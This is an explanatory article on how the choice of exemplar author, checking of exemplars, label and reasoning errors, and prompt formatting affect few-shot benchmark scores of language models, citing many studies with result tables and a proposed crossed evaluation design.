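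Nori and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Chains of thought added 3.4 points, the largest gain, while few-shot exemplars and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 each. They warn that the parts interact, so a different order would have given different numbers. The 3.4 points measure the benefit of including rationales, not the effect of who wrote them.

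Nori and colleagues ran another comparison on MedQA, with five fixed exemplars and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with rationales that clinicians had written for Google's Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% with rationales it had written itself. The difference is about 39 of the 1,273 questions. They suggest that GPT-4's own rationales may suit it better, or that the clinicians' rationales may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question.

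But the rationales also differed in length and detail. One question was about which muscle would help correct a problem with a runner's ribs. The expert chose the pectoralis minor and justified it in one sentence about where the muscle attaches. GPT-4 first named a more obvious muscle, noted that it wasn't among the options, and then explained how the pectoralis minor can move the ribs. The gain could come from this extra reasoning, regardless of who writes it. The comparison also used only one prompt of each kind, and the two prompts may not have used the same five questions. A three-point difference between single exemplar sets is not unusual, so this result is weak evidence that models write better exemplars than experts.

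### When the evaluated model invents its own exemplars

Three projects in 2023 had the evaluated model invent the exemplar questions as well as the solutions. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, told the model to recall three relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the test question, all in one response. They report an average gain of about four points over prompts with and without fixed exemplars, but with smaller models, exemplars retrieved from existing data worked better than invented ones.

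In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had a model write four or five exemplars for each test question, then gave them back to it as an ordinary few-shot prompt. With chains of thought, GPT-3.5 scored 77.0% on GSM8K with its own exemplars and 77.4% with standard ones. On MATH it scored 33.5% with its own and 31.2% with standard ones. On each benchmark, GPT-4's scores with the two kinds of exemplars differed by less than half a point. For ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, the team had taken the rationales in the standard exemplars from GPT-4 rather than from people. GPT-3.5 scored 87.9% with those and 86.9% with its own exemplars.

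Although the GSM8K scores were nearly equal, about 22% of the questions were answered correctly with only one of the two kinds of exemplar.

An invented problem has no answer key, so the evaluator can't filter the drafts by checking their answers against one. Li, Wang and Li read the exemplars used for 20 correct and 20 incorrect GSM8K responses. All five exemplars were right in 13 of the correct cases but in only two of the incorrect ones. They take this as evidence that bad exemplars cause some of the errors, and they may be right. But a hard test question probably also leads the model to invent hard problems, which it then gets wrong because they are hard too.

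Weaker models gain less, and can do much worse. In *Auto-ICL*, Yang, Ma and Wei (2023) tried the prompt from Yasunaga and colleagues on samples of 200 GSM8K questions. GPT-4 scored 92.0% with exemplars it wrote itself and 88.5% with five human-written ones, but GPT-3.5 scored 66.0% with its own exemplars and 73.0% with the human-written ones. Their own method, which adds a set of model-written instructions, also failed on the oldest models they tried. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, text-davinci-001 scored 17.5% when told to think step by step and 3.5% with exemplars and instructions it had written itself.

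These methods may be good for getting answers, but they are awkward for comparing models. Every model gets a different prompt for every question, so the score also depends on how well the model writes exemplars. A person can check eight solutions but not the thousands that such a test produces.

### Dataset solutions, the model's own solutions, or none

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (August 2026) compares the usual options more directly. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral 7B (which Mistral tuned for mathematics), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call the first two "reasoning-specialized", but neither is a reasoning model in the usual sense.

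The dataset exemplars were random questions from the GSM8K training set with the dataset's solutions. For the model-written exemplars, each model solved all 7,500 training questions once. The team kept the solutions with correct final answers and drew exemplars from them at random. There were two versions of the prompt for writing solutions, one with only the problem and one that added "Let's think step by step". The model-written exemplars always came from the model being evaluated. The team repeated each test ten times with different random exemplars and averaged the results.

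These are the accuracies with no exemplars and with eight, in percent:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| No exemplars, told to think step by step | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Dataset solutions | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Dataset solutions and a format instruction | 74.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Own solutions | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Own solutions, written step by step | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

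In all the few-shot rows, the model received a further prompt to state its final answer as a single number, so the differences can't be due to a strict extraction rule.

Mathstral's score fell about ten points with dataset solutions and recovered nearly all of that with its own, though it stayed slightly below its score with no exemplars. Qwen gained less than a point from its own solutions over the matching prompt without exemplars. Llama gained more, and with 16 of its own step-by-step solutions it reached 84.4%, its best result. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that exemplars increasingly distract models that can already lay out a solution, and that evaluators should stop using few-shot prompts with dataset solutions as the standard baseline for such models.

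The case is strong for Mathstral but weaker for Qwen. According to the paper's summary, Qwen scored at most 83.4% with dataset solutions, compared with 88.6% with no exemplars. But the paper's results table lists 87.6% for four dataset solutions without the format instruction, which would make Qwen's loss one point instead of about five.

Llama's results also show that using a model's own solutions isn't enough, since its unprompted ones made worse exemplars than the dataset's. In one example from the paper, Llama states a wrong answer, finds the right number partway through its explanation and then returns to the wrong one. The filter would discard that solution, but it would keep others that give the answer before the reasoning if the answer was right. When the team asked Llama to think step by step, its solutions made better exemplars than the dataset's. With eight exemplars, the change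 in prompting made a difference of about six points, more than the gap between either set of Llama's solutions and the dataset's.

### Why the author might matter

Exemplars by different authors usually differ in style, length and choice of problems all at once, and most experiments change several of these together.

A model may do better with exemplars that resemble its own writing because it doesn't have to imitate an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. Pushkin and colleagues favor this explanation, and some of their results fit it well. GSM8K solutions put a special marker before the final answer. Qwen failed to give a valid answer in that form 96.5% of the time with one exemplar from the dataset, but only 4.6% of the time with 16. As it adopted the format, its accuracy under lenient extraction fell from 86.9% to 84.5%. The format instruction, which made Qwen use the marker at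 once, lowered accuracy by another few points. However, GSM8K's solutions differ from Qwen's in more than style, so these results don't isolate the effect of style.

Models copy the wording of exemplars. Alazraki and colleagues compared the rationales models wrote with those written for the exemplars, measuring how many pairs of neighboring words they shared. The average similarity was 0.152 when the prompt included the exemplars' rationales and 0.086 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which left them out. They suspect that this copying holds models back, but the measurement doesn't show whether it changed any answers.

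In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues kept the exemplar questions the same and replaced one human-written rationale at a time with a version by PaLM, then Google's largest model. They sampled 1,024 rationales for each exemplar question and kept only those that led to the correct answer. On four language tasks, PaLM's score varied substantially with the rationale, and its own versions often did better than the human ones. Since the questions didn't change, the difference must come from the rationales. No other model wrote a set for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether PaLM did better because the rationales were in its own style. PaLM also saw the human rationales for the other exemplars while writing, which probably made the styles more similar.

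**Length and detail.** Longer rationales show more steps, so a model that copies them may skip fewer steps itself. This could account for the whole Medprompt difference. Very short solutions could have the opposite effect. Li, Wang and Li found that the programs GPT-3.5 wrote as exemplars for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had about seven lines, compared with 7.8 for the reference solutions. The model's score fell slightly as they added more of these exemplars. They suggest that the short programs made the tasks look simpler than they were, but this is a guess based on a small difference in length.

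*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that when models shortened few-shot prompts, the longer of the shortened prompts worked more reliably on other models. But each length came from a different model, so the effects of length and authorship can't be separated there either. No author in these experiments wrote the same solutions at two lengths, which would be the obvious way to separate them.

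Discarding wrong drafts changes which questions end up in the prompt. Suppose the pool has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and the model writing the solutions gets 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right. Filtering leaves 57 easy questions and 20 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 40% to 26%. With a weaker model that solves only a fifth of the hard questions, the share would fall to about 12%, if it did equally well on the easy ones. The two models' example sets would then differ in difficulty even if their writing were identical.

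The model-written exemplars in the August 2026 study have this problem because they come only from questions that the model solved, while the dataset exemplars come from the whole training set. The effect on GSM8K is probably modest, since the models solve most of the questions, but nobody measured it. The team did test extra filtering, though the results are little evidence about the effect of using only solved questions. The filtering cut off text after the solution and removed solutions with apparent gaps in the reasoning. It changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points for Mathstral and Qwen. For Llama's unprompted solutions, it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points, which suggests that cleaning helps when the drafts are messy.

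An evaluator can avoid most of the selection effect by choosing the example questions before the model drafts any solutions. If the model fails on one, a person can correct the solution, or the evaluator can have a different author write the whole set, but swapping in an easier question brings the bias back.

### Tests that cross authors with evaluated models

To find out whether models do best with their own solutions, researchers need to give each model both its own and another model's. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, come closest. They sampled ten solutions to each training problem and compared exemplars from the evaluated model, from a stronger model and from the dataset. Qwen3 8B is a reasoning model, and they left its thinking on. Its accuracy on number theory problems from MATH, averaged over five exemplar orders, was as follows:

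| Exemplars | Dataset | Written by Qwen3 14B | Written by Qwen3 8B itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| 64 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 81.2 | 88.5 |

Chung and colleagues write that self-written exemplars consistently do best, but in this table that is true only with 64 or 128 exemplars. With 16 or 32, the stronger author's solutions were more than two points better. Most evaluations use fewer than 16, so for them the table doesn't support having a model write its own.

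Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result on geometry. It scored 35.6% with 16 of its own solutions, 33.5% with solutions by Qwen2.5 14B and 23.6% with the dataset's. The scores for Llama's own solutions are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for solutions with wrong final answers, so Llama apparently did better with its own incorrect work than with the dataset's correct solutions. This suggests that style or difficulty matters more than correctness, at least for a weak model on hard problems. But selecting wrong answers also selects harder problems, so the sets differ in their problems as well as in who wrote the solutions.

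Another of their experiments suggests that the content of a rationale may matter little at ordinary shot counts. They replaced every rationale in a geometry prompt with the one from the first exemplar, so nearly all of them explained the wrong problem. With 16 exemplars, Qwen3 8B scored 57.6% either way, and Qwen3 14B did slightly better with the mismatched rationales. Both models lost accuracy only at 128 exemplars, by 1.3 and 2.5 points. If a model can do without the right rationale, it probably doesn't matter much which author explained the problem better. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the author's style, because the repeated rationale has a style too.

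Cheng and colleagues used solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, as exemplars on GSM8K and MATH. R1's solutions were so long that the team used at most four exemplars. The three models that received these exemplars all came from the Qwen2.5 family, and none wrote exemplars for the others.

Related work on passing reasoning between models addresses different questions. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave one model another's reasoning about the same problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, much of the benefit came from the answer appearing in the text, but an exemplar doesn't contain the test question's answer. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, drew general advice from one model's errors and found that it sometimes helped other models too. GPT-5.4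 wrote all the advice, so the experiment varied which model's errors the advice addressed, but not which model wrote it.

The evidence on author models is therefore limited. Exemplars from different sources can lead to different scores, but none of these experiments has each model solve the same problems and then tests every author model's solutions on every model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* tests every combination of author model and tested model, with ten runs each, but it uses shortened prompts instead of worked solutions.

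### A design for such a test

In the following design, two models, M and N, and one person each write example solutions. Both models are also evaluated, which makes it possible to tell whether examples help a model because they are good or because the model wrote them itself.

The evaluator draws 40 questions from a benchmark's training set and divides them into five groups of eight before any solutions are written. All three authors solve all 40, seeing only the questions. They get the same instructions, including a target of 80 to 120 words and a fixed final line. M and N have up to three drafts per question, and the evaluator takes the first with the correct answer. If any author fails on a question, the evaluator replaces that question for all three and records the replacement. A checker then reads every solution without knowing who wrote it.

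Each group of questions now gives three prompts that differ only in the text of the solutions. Evaluating two models on all the prompts takes 30 runs, and running each model once without exemplars brings the total to 32. With 1,000 test questions per run, this produces 32,000 responses.

Suppose the average accuracies over the five groups are these:

| Author | M's score | N's score |
|---|---|---|
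| M | 84 | 79 |
| N | 82 | 81 |
| Human | 80 | 78 |

Write $a_{w,e}$ for the accuracy of evaluated model $e$ with exemplars by author $w$. The average advantage of a model's own solutions over the other model's is

$$\frac{(a_{M,M} - a_{N,M}) + (a_{N,N} - a_{M,N})}{2} = \frac{(84 - 82) + (81 - 79)}{2} = 2$$

Each bracket compares two authors on the same evaluated model, so M being the stronger model overall doesn't affect the result. If M wrote better exemplars for everyone, the first bracket would rise and the second would fall by the same amount. In this example, M and N are equally good authors, since the average score is 81.5 with either one's exemplars, and each model scores two points higher with its own exemplars than with the other's. M leads N by five points with M's exemplars, one with N's and two with the human's, so an evaluator who used only M's exemplars would report more than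 double the lead found with the human's.

The evaluator should calculate the advantage separately for each group of questions to see how much it varies. If two equally good prompts give different results on 14% of questions, as in the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, chance gives the advantage a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.14 / 2000}$, or 0.8 points, for one group. For the average of five groups, the uncertainty is roughly 0.4 points, or somewhat more because the groups share the same test questions. The evaluator should therefore be able to detect a two-point advantage but not a half-point one.

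Two additions would separate the remaining causes, length and selection. To test length, each author should write a second version of each of their own solutions, about twice as long. If M expanded the person's solutions instead, the result would be partly M's work. To test selection, the person also solves the questions that M or N failed, and the evaluator uses these solutions in place of easier ones in some of the human-written prompts. Since the author is the same, any consistent change in score must come from the choice of problems.

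One person's writing can't represent human writing in general, so a claim about people and models would need several human authors. Wei and colleagues told their three writers only to write out the steps that led to the answer, and scores on the coin task varied widely between writers. If the evaluator only wants a fair comparison of M and N and can't run the whole grid, the simplest precaution is to have a third model write the examples, preferably one from a different developer than either M or N.

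## Checking the written solutions by hand

Comparing final answers with the answer key removes many bad drafts, but a person still has to read the reasoning. A prompt rarely has more than a dozen examples, so the checker can read every one in full.

### What the checker has to establish

The checker asks six questions about each solution:

1. Is the final answer right? It is best to solve the problem before reading the draft, because a fluent solution can make its own answer look obvious.
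2. Does every step follow from the question or from an earlier step? This covers the facts and conventions behind a solution as well as its arithmetic.
3. Is any step missing? A person can fill a small gap without noticing it, but the evaluated model may copy the jump.
4. Does the solution match the template? A quick test is to run the extraction program on the exemplar itself and see whether it finds the right answer.
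5. If the rationale is a program, does it run? The checker should run it in the environment that the evaluation will use and compare the output with the answer.
6. Does the solution contain anything from the test? The evaluator has already searched the questions for overlap, but the author model may have added an illustration of its own that resembles a test item.

If the checker's answer disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found 40 cases of identical texts with conflicting labels in a set of about 4,700 human-labelled news reports of protests. If the key is wrong, asking the author model for new drafts until one matches it would only produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

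### A right answer from wrong reasoning

This invented draft would pass any filter that looks only at the answer:

```
Problem: A class has 12 boys and 12 girls. A third of the boys and
half of the girls wear glasses. How many students wear glasses?
Solution: The class has 12 + 12 = 24 students. The average of 1/3
and 1/2 is 5/12, so 5/12 of the class wears glasses. That makes
5/12 * 24 = 10 students.
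Final answer: 10
```

The solution's calculations are all correct, and so is its answer of 10, since 4 of the 12 boys and 6 of the 12 girls wear glasses. But it averages the two shares, 1/3 and 1/2, which works only because there are as many boys as girls, and it doesn't state this condition. With 24 girls, the correct answer would be 4 + 12 = 16, but the same method gives 5/12 × 36 = 15. An evaluated model that copies the method will get wrong answers when the groups differ in size.

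The checker can catch this kind of mistake by changing one number in the question and following the draft's steps again. The same test works on programs, where the checker changes an input and compares the output with an answer worked out by hand.

### Two checking protocols

The GPT-4o drafts that people audited for EffiReason-Bench all have the same layout: a question, numbered reasoning steps and a final answer. For mathematics questions, the steps list the key intermediate calculations. For logic and commonsense questions, they go from the premises through a rule of inference to the conclusion, and briefly explain why each wrong option is rejected. The fixed layout probably makes the drafts easier to check, because a missing premise or unexplained option is noticeable.

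Huang and colleagues used the same exemplar lists throughout, so a single audit covered all the few-shot runs, but any error it missed was also in all of them. They don't report how many drafts the audit changed. They describe two rounds of human verification for the solutions they added to CommonsenseQA and LogiQA, but not for the exemplars.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe their check in more detail in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, though they checked benchmark questions rather than exemplars. They used GPT-4o to extract compensation calculations from Chinese court documents and make three datasets. Three reviewers with legal training each reviewed one dataset, then half of each of the other two, correcting mismatches and clarifying reasoning. The team then drew 50 random items from each dataset and would recheck the whole dataset if they found a single error.

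That last rule is less strict than it sounds. If 2% of the items are still wrong, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of containing no errors. If 5% are wrong, the chance is 8%. A clean sample therefore makes an error rate much above 5% unlikely, provided the reviewers notice every error in it, but is only weak evidence against lower rates. With eight exemplars, the second reader should read them all. Going back over everything after finding one error is still useful, because the author model may have made the same mistake elsewhere.

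### How much wrong labels matter

The best-known evidence that errors do little harm comes from classification and multiple-choice tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues put 16 examples in each prompt and gave them random labels. Most models scored 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

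Some random labels are correct by luck, so the team also tried making every label wrong. They tested two models on both kinds of task, and in three of the four cases, the wrong labels kept at least 92% of the gain over having no exemplars. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, the score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above the score without exemplars. Replacing the exemplar texts with unrelated sentences was usually worse, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups.

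Some models are more sensitive to wrong labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba2 and Zamba2, two small models that don't use the standard transformer design, gained little from correct labels but got much worse when all the labels were wrong.

Random mistakes follow no pattern, so the model doesn't learn a consistent wrong rule from them. Giving every exemplar the same label can do much more damage. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm, then gave all eight exemplars the same label and tested six base models on items from the other class. Every model scored 12% or lower, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. The test is severe by design, since a model that only repeats the label it has seen gets every such item wrong. Even so, Qwen3 8B scored 42% when one of the eight exemplars had a different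 label, compared with 0% when all eight had the same one.

Mishra and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of consistent error. For each test item, they retrieved similar texts as exemplars, then swapped the names of two categories, such as "assassination" and "terrorism" in reports of political violence in Pakistan. The prompt still contained the correct definitions. They measured weighted F1, which gives common labels more weight than macro F1 does. On the Pakistani reports, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.806 to 0.430. Across two models and three datasets, the losses ranged from 0.027 to 0.376.

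Mishra and colleagues point out that their tests don't show what a single mislabelled exemplar would do. But an author model's errors may well follow a pattern. If the model draws the boundary between two categories in the wrong place, it will probably mislabel several exemplars in the same direction.

### How much wrong reasoning matters

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the reasoning in Wei and colleagues' exemplars with nonsense but kept the correct answers. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. In the new rationale, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adding 35 gives 45, and subtracting an unexplained 6 gives the correct answer, 39.

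With invalid rationales in the exemplars, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% on 800 GSM8K questions, compared with 48.5% with valid rationales and 15.4% with answers alone. The model didn't copy the invalid reasoning, and when it got an answer right, its own reasoning was nearly always sound.

Replacing valid rationales with invalid ones lost about nine of the 33 points that the valid ones had added, which left 73% of the gain. Wang and colleagues call the loss small because the model kept over 80% of its total score. The model answered 134 questions correctly only with the valid rationales and 62 only with the invalid ones, so the loss isn't due to chance. A nine-point difference could easily reverse a comparison between two models.

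Some other changes lowered accuracy more than bad logic did. When the steps were in scrambled order, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When the rationales used numbers and wording unrelated to their questions, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no rationales at all. A checker should therefore make sure that each rationale belongs to its question, ideally again after any copying and pasting.

Later models seem less sensitive to invalid exemplars. According to *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), the same exemplars barely changed the GSM8K accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which scored 79.2% and 89.5% with them. These models may gain so little from GSM8K exemplars that invalid ones do little harm.

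The number of bad exemplars matters too. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) damaged every exemplar in a prompt by swapping operators in the reasoning, such as plus for minus, or by replacing the final answer with a random number. This made little difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, accuracy fell by about half on both GSM8K and a set of questions about dates. On the yes-or-no coin-flip task, reversed answers did the most harm because the model learned to give the opposite answer, while damaged reasoning did little. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model relies mainly on its training when the prompt contains a few exemplars and increasingly on the prompt when it contains many.

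### Deliberately weakened exemplars

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite good exemplars so that their reasoning was poorer. GPT-4o then graded both versions from 1 to 10, with no indication of which was which. It gave the originals 8 and the weakened ones between 3 and 5.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percent, on competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and puzzles about assigning people to tasks (MuSR team allocation):

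| Exemplars | MATH500 | GPQA | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 43.0 | 56.2 |
| Original | 75.2 | 41.3 | 77.0 |
| Weakened | 73.7 | 41.1 | 57.5 |
| Second ordinary set | 74.5 | 41.5 | 57.8 |
| Third ordinary set | 75.0 | 38.9 | 60.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, weakening the exemplars lowered scores by 1.5 points or less, but the originals weren't helping there, since the model did better without any. On team allocation, the originals raised the score by about 21 points, and weakening them removed nearly all of that gain.

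Two other sets of exemplars, which Lee and colleagues had not tried to weaken, did almost as badly as the set with bad reasoning, so the 20-point drop doesn't show that bad reasoning has that effect wherever exemplars matter. The original exemplars probably showed something unusually useful about these puzzles that the rewritten and replacement exemplars lacked. A checker who looked only for errors would have accepted the other two sets without knowing how much better the original was.

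Huang and colleagues damaged their exemplars more mechanically, by deleting, shuffling or repeating steps. They also shifted numbers by small amounts in mathematics and reversed connecting words in the other subjects, so that "therefore" became "however". They tested Qwen2.5 7B with four prompting methods and report the results only as curves, so the exact losses aren't available. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lost little. The methods that ask for very short reasoning lost most, especially in mathematics. Skeleton-of-Thought, which outlines an answer before filling it in, was fairly stable.

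Reusing frozen exemplars is slightly less fair than it appears, because the same leftover errors lower some methods' scores more than others'.

### When the model builds on the error

An exemplar is about a different problem from the test question, so its wrong numbers usually don't affect the model's answer. Errors in a partial solution to the test question are much more harmful. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models flawed partial solutions to mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy by 50 to 60% in small models, while unnecessary steps reduced it by 0 to 6%. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave the right answer only 35% of the time when it received sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer line.

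Exemplars can cause similar trouble if they closely resemble the test question. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copied an exemplar's steps, and sometimes its conclusion, because the two questions shared wording. In one case, the exemplar split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to around 18, to make two numbers as close as possible. The test question also used the digits 1 to 8 but asked about divisibility by 22. The model applied the same split, which suited the exemplar's problem, and overlooked what divisibility requires. Checking is therefore especially important for prompts built by retrieving the exemplars most similar to each test question.

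Most of these experiments damage every exemplar in the prompt, whereas a reasonably careful checker might miss an error in only one. A single bad step among eight solutions probably lowers accuracy by much less than the figures above. The main exception is an error in the only exemplar that shows a particular label or convention, because no other exemplar shows the correct usage.

### How many errors get past the checker

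There seems to be little direct evidence on how often people notice errors in fluent solutions written by models. Neither protocol described above comes with a count of the errors reviewers found or missed. People do overlook errors in exemplars, though. *Watch Your Steps* corrected the swapped coordinates and the split film title after they had already appeared in published prompts.

It is also easy to become confident too early. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write reading-comprehension questions, and one of the three judged whether the questions followed the annotation guidelines for DROP, an existing benchmark. All the questions passed in a sample of 16, but only 88.7% did in a sample of about 100. If the true rate is 88.7%, a sample of 16 will be perfect about 15% of the time. A perfect sample was more likely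 here because the team kept revising the prompt and testing it on small samples until every question in one passed. A checker who finds no errors in the first few drafts should read the rest just as carefully.

The effect of an imperfect check is easy to calculate. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, and the checker catches 80% of those and repairs them properly. Each finished exemplar then has a 2% chance of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains in a set of eight is

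$$1 - (1 - 0.10 \times 0.20)^8 = 1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15$$

Without a check, it is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. If the checker catches only half of the errors, it is 34%.

A second checker who also catches 80% would reduce the 15% to about 3%, but only if the two checkers miss different errors. Some mistakes are hard for anyone to see. If one error in ten is undetectable to both checkers, and each still catches 80% overall, the chance of a remaining error is between 8 and 9%. The second checker should therefore work differently from the first, for example by solving the problems from scratch or changing the numbers in them.

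Errors in the drafts may be correlated. If the author model misreads a rule that applies to several questions, it may get all of them wrong. The checker has more chances to spot a repeated mistake, but if they miss it, several examples in the prompt will apply the same wrong rule.

An evaluator can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the checker finds. The planted errors should include plausible ones like the averaging mistake, because typing errors are easier to spot. The estimate will be rough. If a checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the chance that a set of eight checked solutions still has at least one is then between 6% and 29%.

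### Accepting, editing and rewriting

An accepted draft is the author model's work and a rewritten one is the checker's, but edited drafts are harder to classify. If the glasses solution had ended with "5/12 * 24 = 11", changing 11 to 10 would correct the arithmetic and keep the model's method and style. Replacing the average with separate calculations for boys and girls might change only a sentence or two, but the method would then be the checker's. A workable rule is to count corrections to a number, a name or the answer line as edits, and any change to the method or the number of steps as a rewrite.

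For an ordinary evaluation, mixed authorship is usually fine, and it matters more that an exemplar is correct than that one author wrote all of it. Mixed authorship becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to compare exemplar sets by different authors. If the checker rewrites one of model M's eight solutions and four of model N's eight, half of N's set is in the checker's words. If the two sets then give similar scores, the reason may be that the checker repaired the weaker one. Lee and colleagues' experiment has a related weakness, since having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the exemplars may have changed their style along with their reasoning.

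To keep the author model's style, the checker can describe the error and ask the model for a new draft. This helps the model, so every author model in a comparison should get the same kind of help and the same number of attempts. The checker can also reject the draft and request a new one without explaining why. If the new drafts have the same error rate and go through the same check, the chance of a remaining error rises from 15 to 16%, because some of the replacements are wrong too.

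Edits can also introduce errors. A checker who changes a number in the third step may forget that the fifth step uses it. After any change, someone should reread the whole solution and rerun both its code and the extraction program. Keeping the original drafts lets the evaluator report how much the checker changed.

### What a validity check misses

A set of exemplars can be poor even if every solution in it is valid. Gill and colleagues found a similar problem with test questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to make new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, including altered passages and questions that test whether a model notices a small change in meaning. In a user study, language-processing researchers generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's alterations to the human ones because they followed the guidelines better. But the human versions were harder for the evaluated models, and the models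 ranked differently on the two versions.

Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred the generated alterations because simpler alterations could follow the guidelines more easily. The same thing could happen with exemplars, although their study didn't test this. A short, tidy solution to an easy problem is quick to verify, so a checker may approve it and reject a longer one with an awkward but necessary step. After enough of these decisions, the prompt contains eight correct solutions, all to problems easier than those in the test.

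The checker should also read the accepted solutions side by side. It helps to count the steps in each and compare that with the number a typical development question needs. The checker can also look for repeated answers, a single method that solves every problem, or a shortcut such as always using every number in the question. If the set looks too easy, the evaluator should add a harder question and have the author model solve it. The checker should then review that solution as carefully as the others.

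## Setting the format of the prompt

The evaluator now has a set of correct solutions and needs a template to put them in. Some studies have measured differences of tens of points from small formatting choices, such as a colon after a label or a blank line between exemplars, though part of the difference may come from how evaluators score the answers.

### The parts of a template

The template of the library and pencil prompt has these parts:

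| Part | In that prompt | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Solve each problem. End with a line that gives the final answer." | No instruction, or a longer one |
| Labels | "Problem" and "Solution" | "Q" and "A", or capitals |
| Between a label and its text | A colon and a space | A line break, a double colon |
| Between exemplars | A blank line | One line break, a "#" sign |
| Answer line | "Final answer: 26" | "#### 26", or a number in `\boxed{}` |
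| Placement | One block of text | A conversation in which each exemplar is a question and a reply |

A multiple-choice template also needs option labels, such as "A.", "(A)" or "1)". In code exemplars, line breaks and indentation can be part of the program, so the evaluator has less freedom to change them.

The separator between exemplars shows the model where one problem ends and the next begins. It also helps the evaluation software find the end of the model's answer. A base model may answer the test question and then invent and solve a new one. If the software doesn't cut the response at the separator or the next label, a rule that takes the last number as the answer will pick up the answer to the invented problem.

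For chat models, the evaluator can put all the exemplars and the test question in one user message, or present each exemplar as an earlier exchange in the conversation. With the second option, the model's chat format marks where each exemplar starts and ends, so the choice of separator probably matters less.

### Measurements on older models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the exemplars and their order fixed and changed only spacing, punctuation, capitalization and option marks. They tried 10 random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Llama 2 13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, the median difference was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

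In one task, the model sorted short passages into four types of stereotype. With one exemplar, Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% when the labels were "passage:" and "answer:" and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would give 25%, so with the colons the model probably kept choosing a wrong category.

The effects followed few general rules. Labels in capitals lowered accuracy by 10 points on one task and raised it by 7 on another. The punctuation after a label and the numbering style had more consistent effects.

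The gap between the best and worst formats also tends to grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A gap measured over 10 formats is therefore not directly comparable with one measured over 30.

### Changing one character

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between exemplars. They tried 29 punctuation marks and symbols and the line break on four instruction-tuned models, with all the exemplars in one user message. The benchmarks were MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and CommonsenseQA. These are the lowest and highest accuracies across the 30 characters, in percent:

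| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7–52.0 | 41.9–47.7 | 22.3–51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8–60.2 | 59.2–69.7 | 65.0–81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1–65.0 | 47.0–48.8 | 77.6–82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2–80.2 | 67.2–69.8 | 35.0–74.9 |

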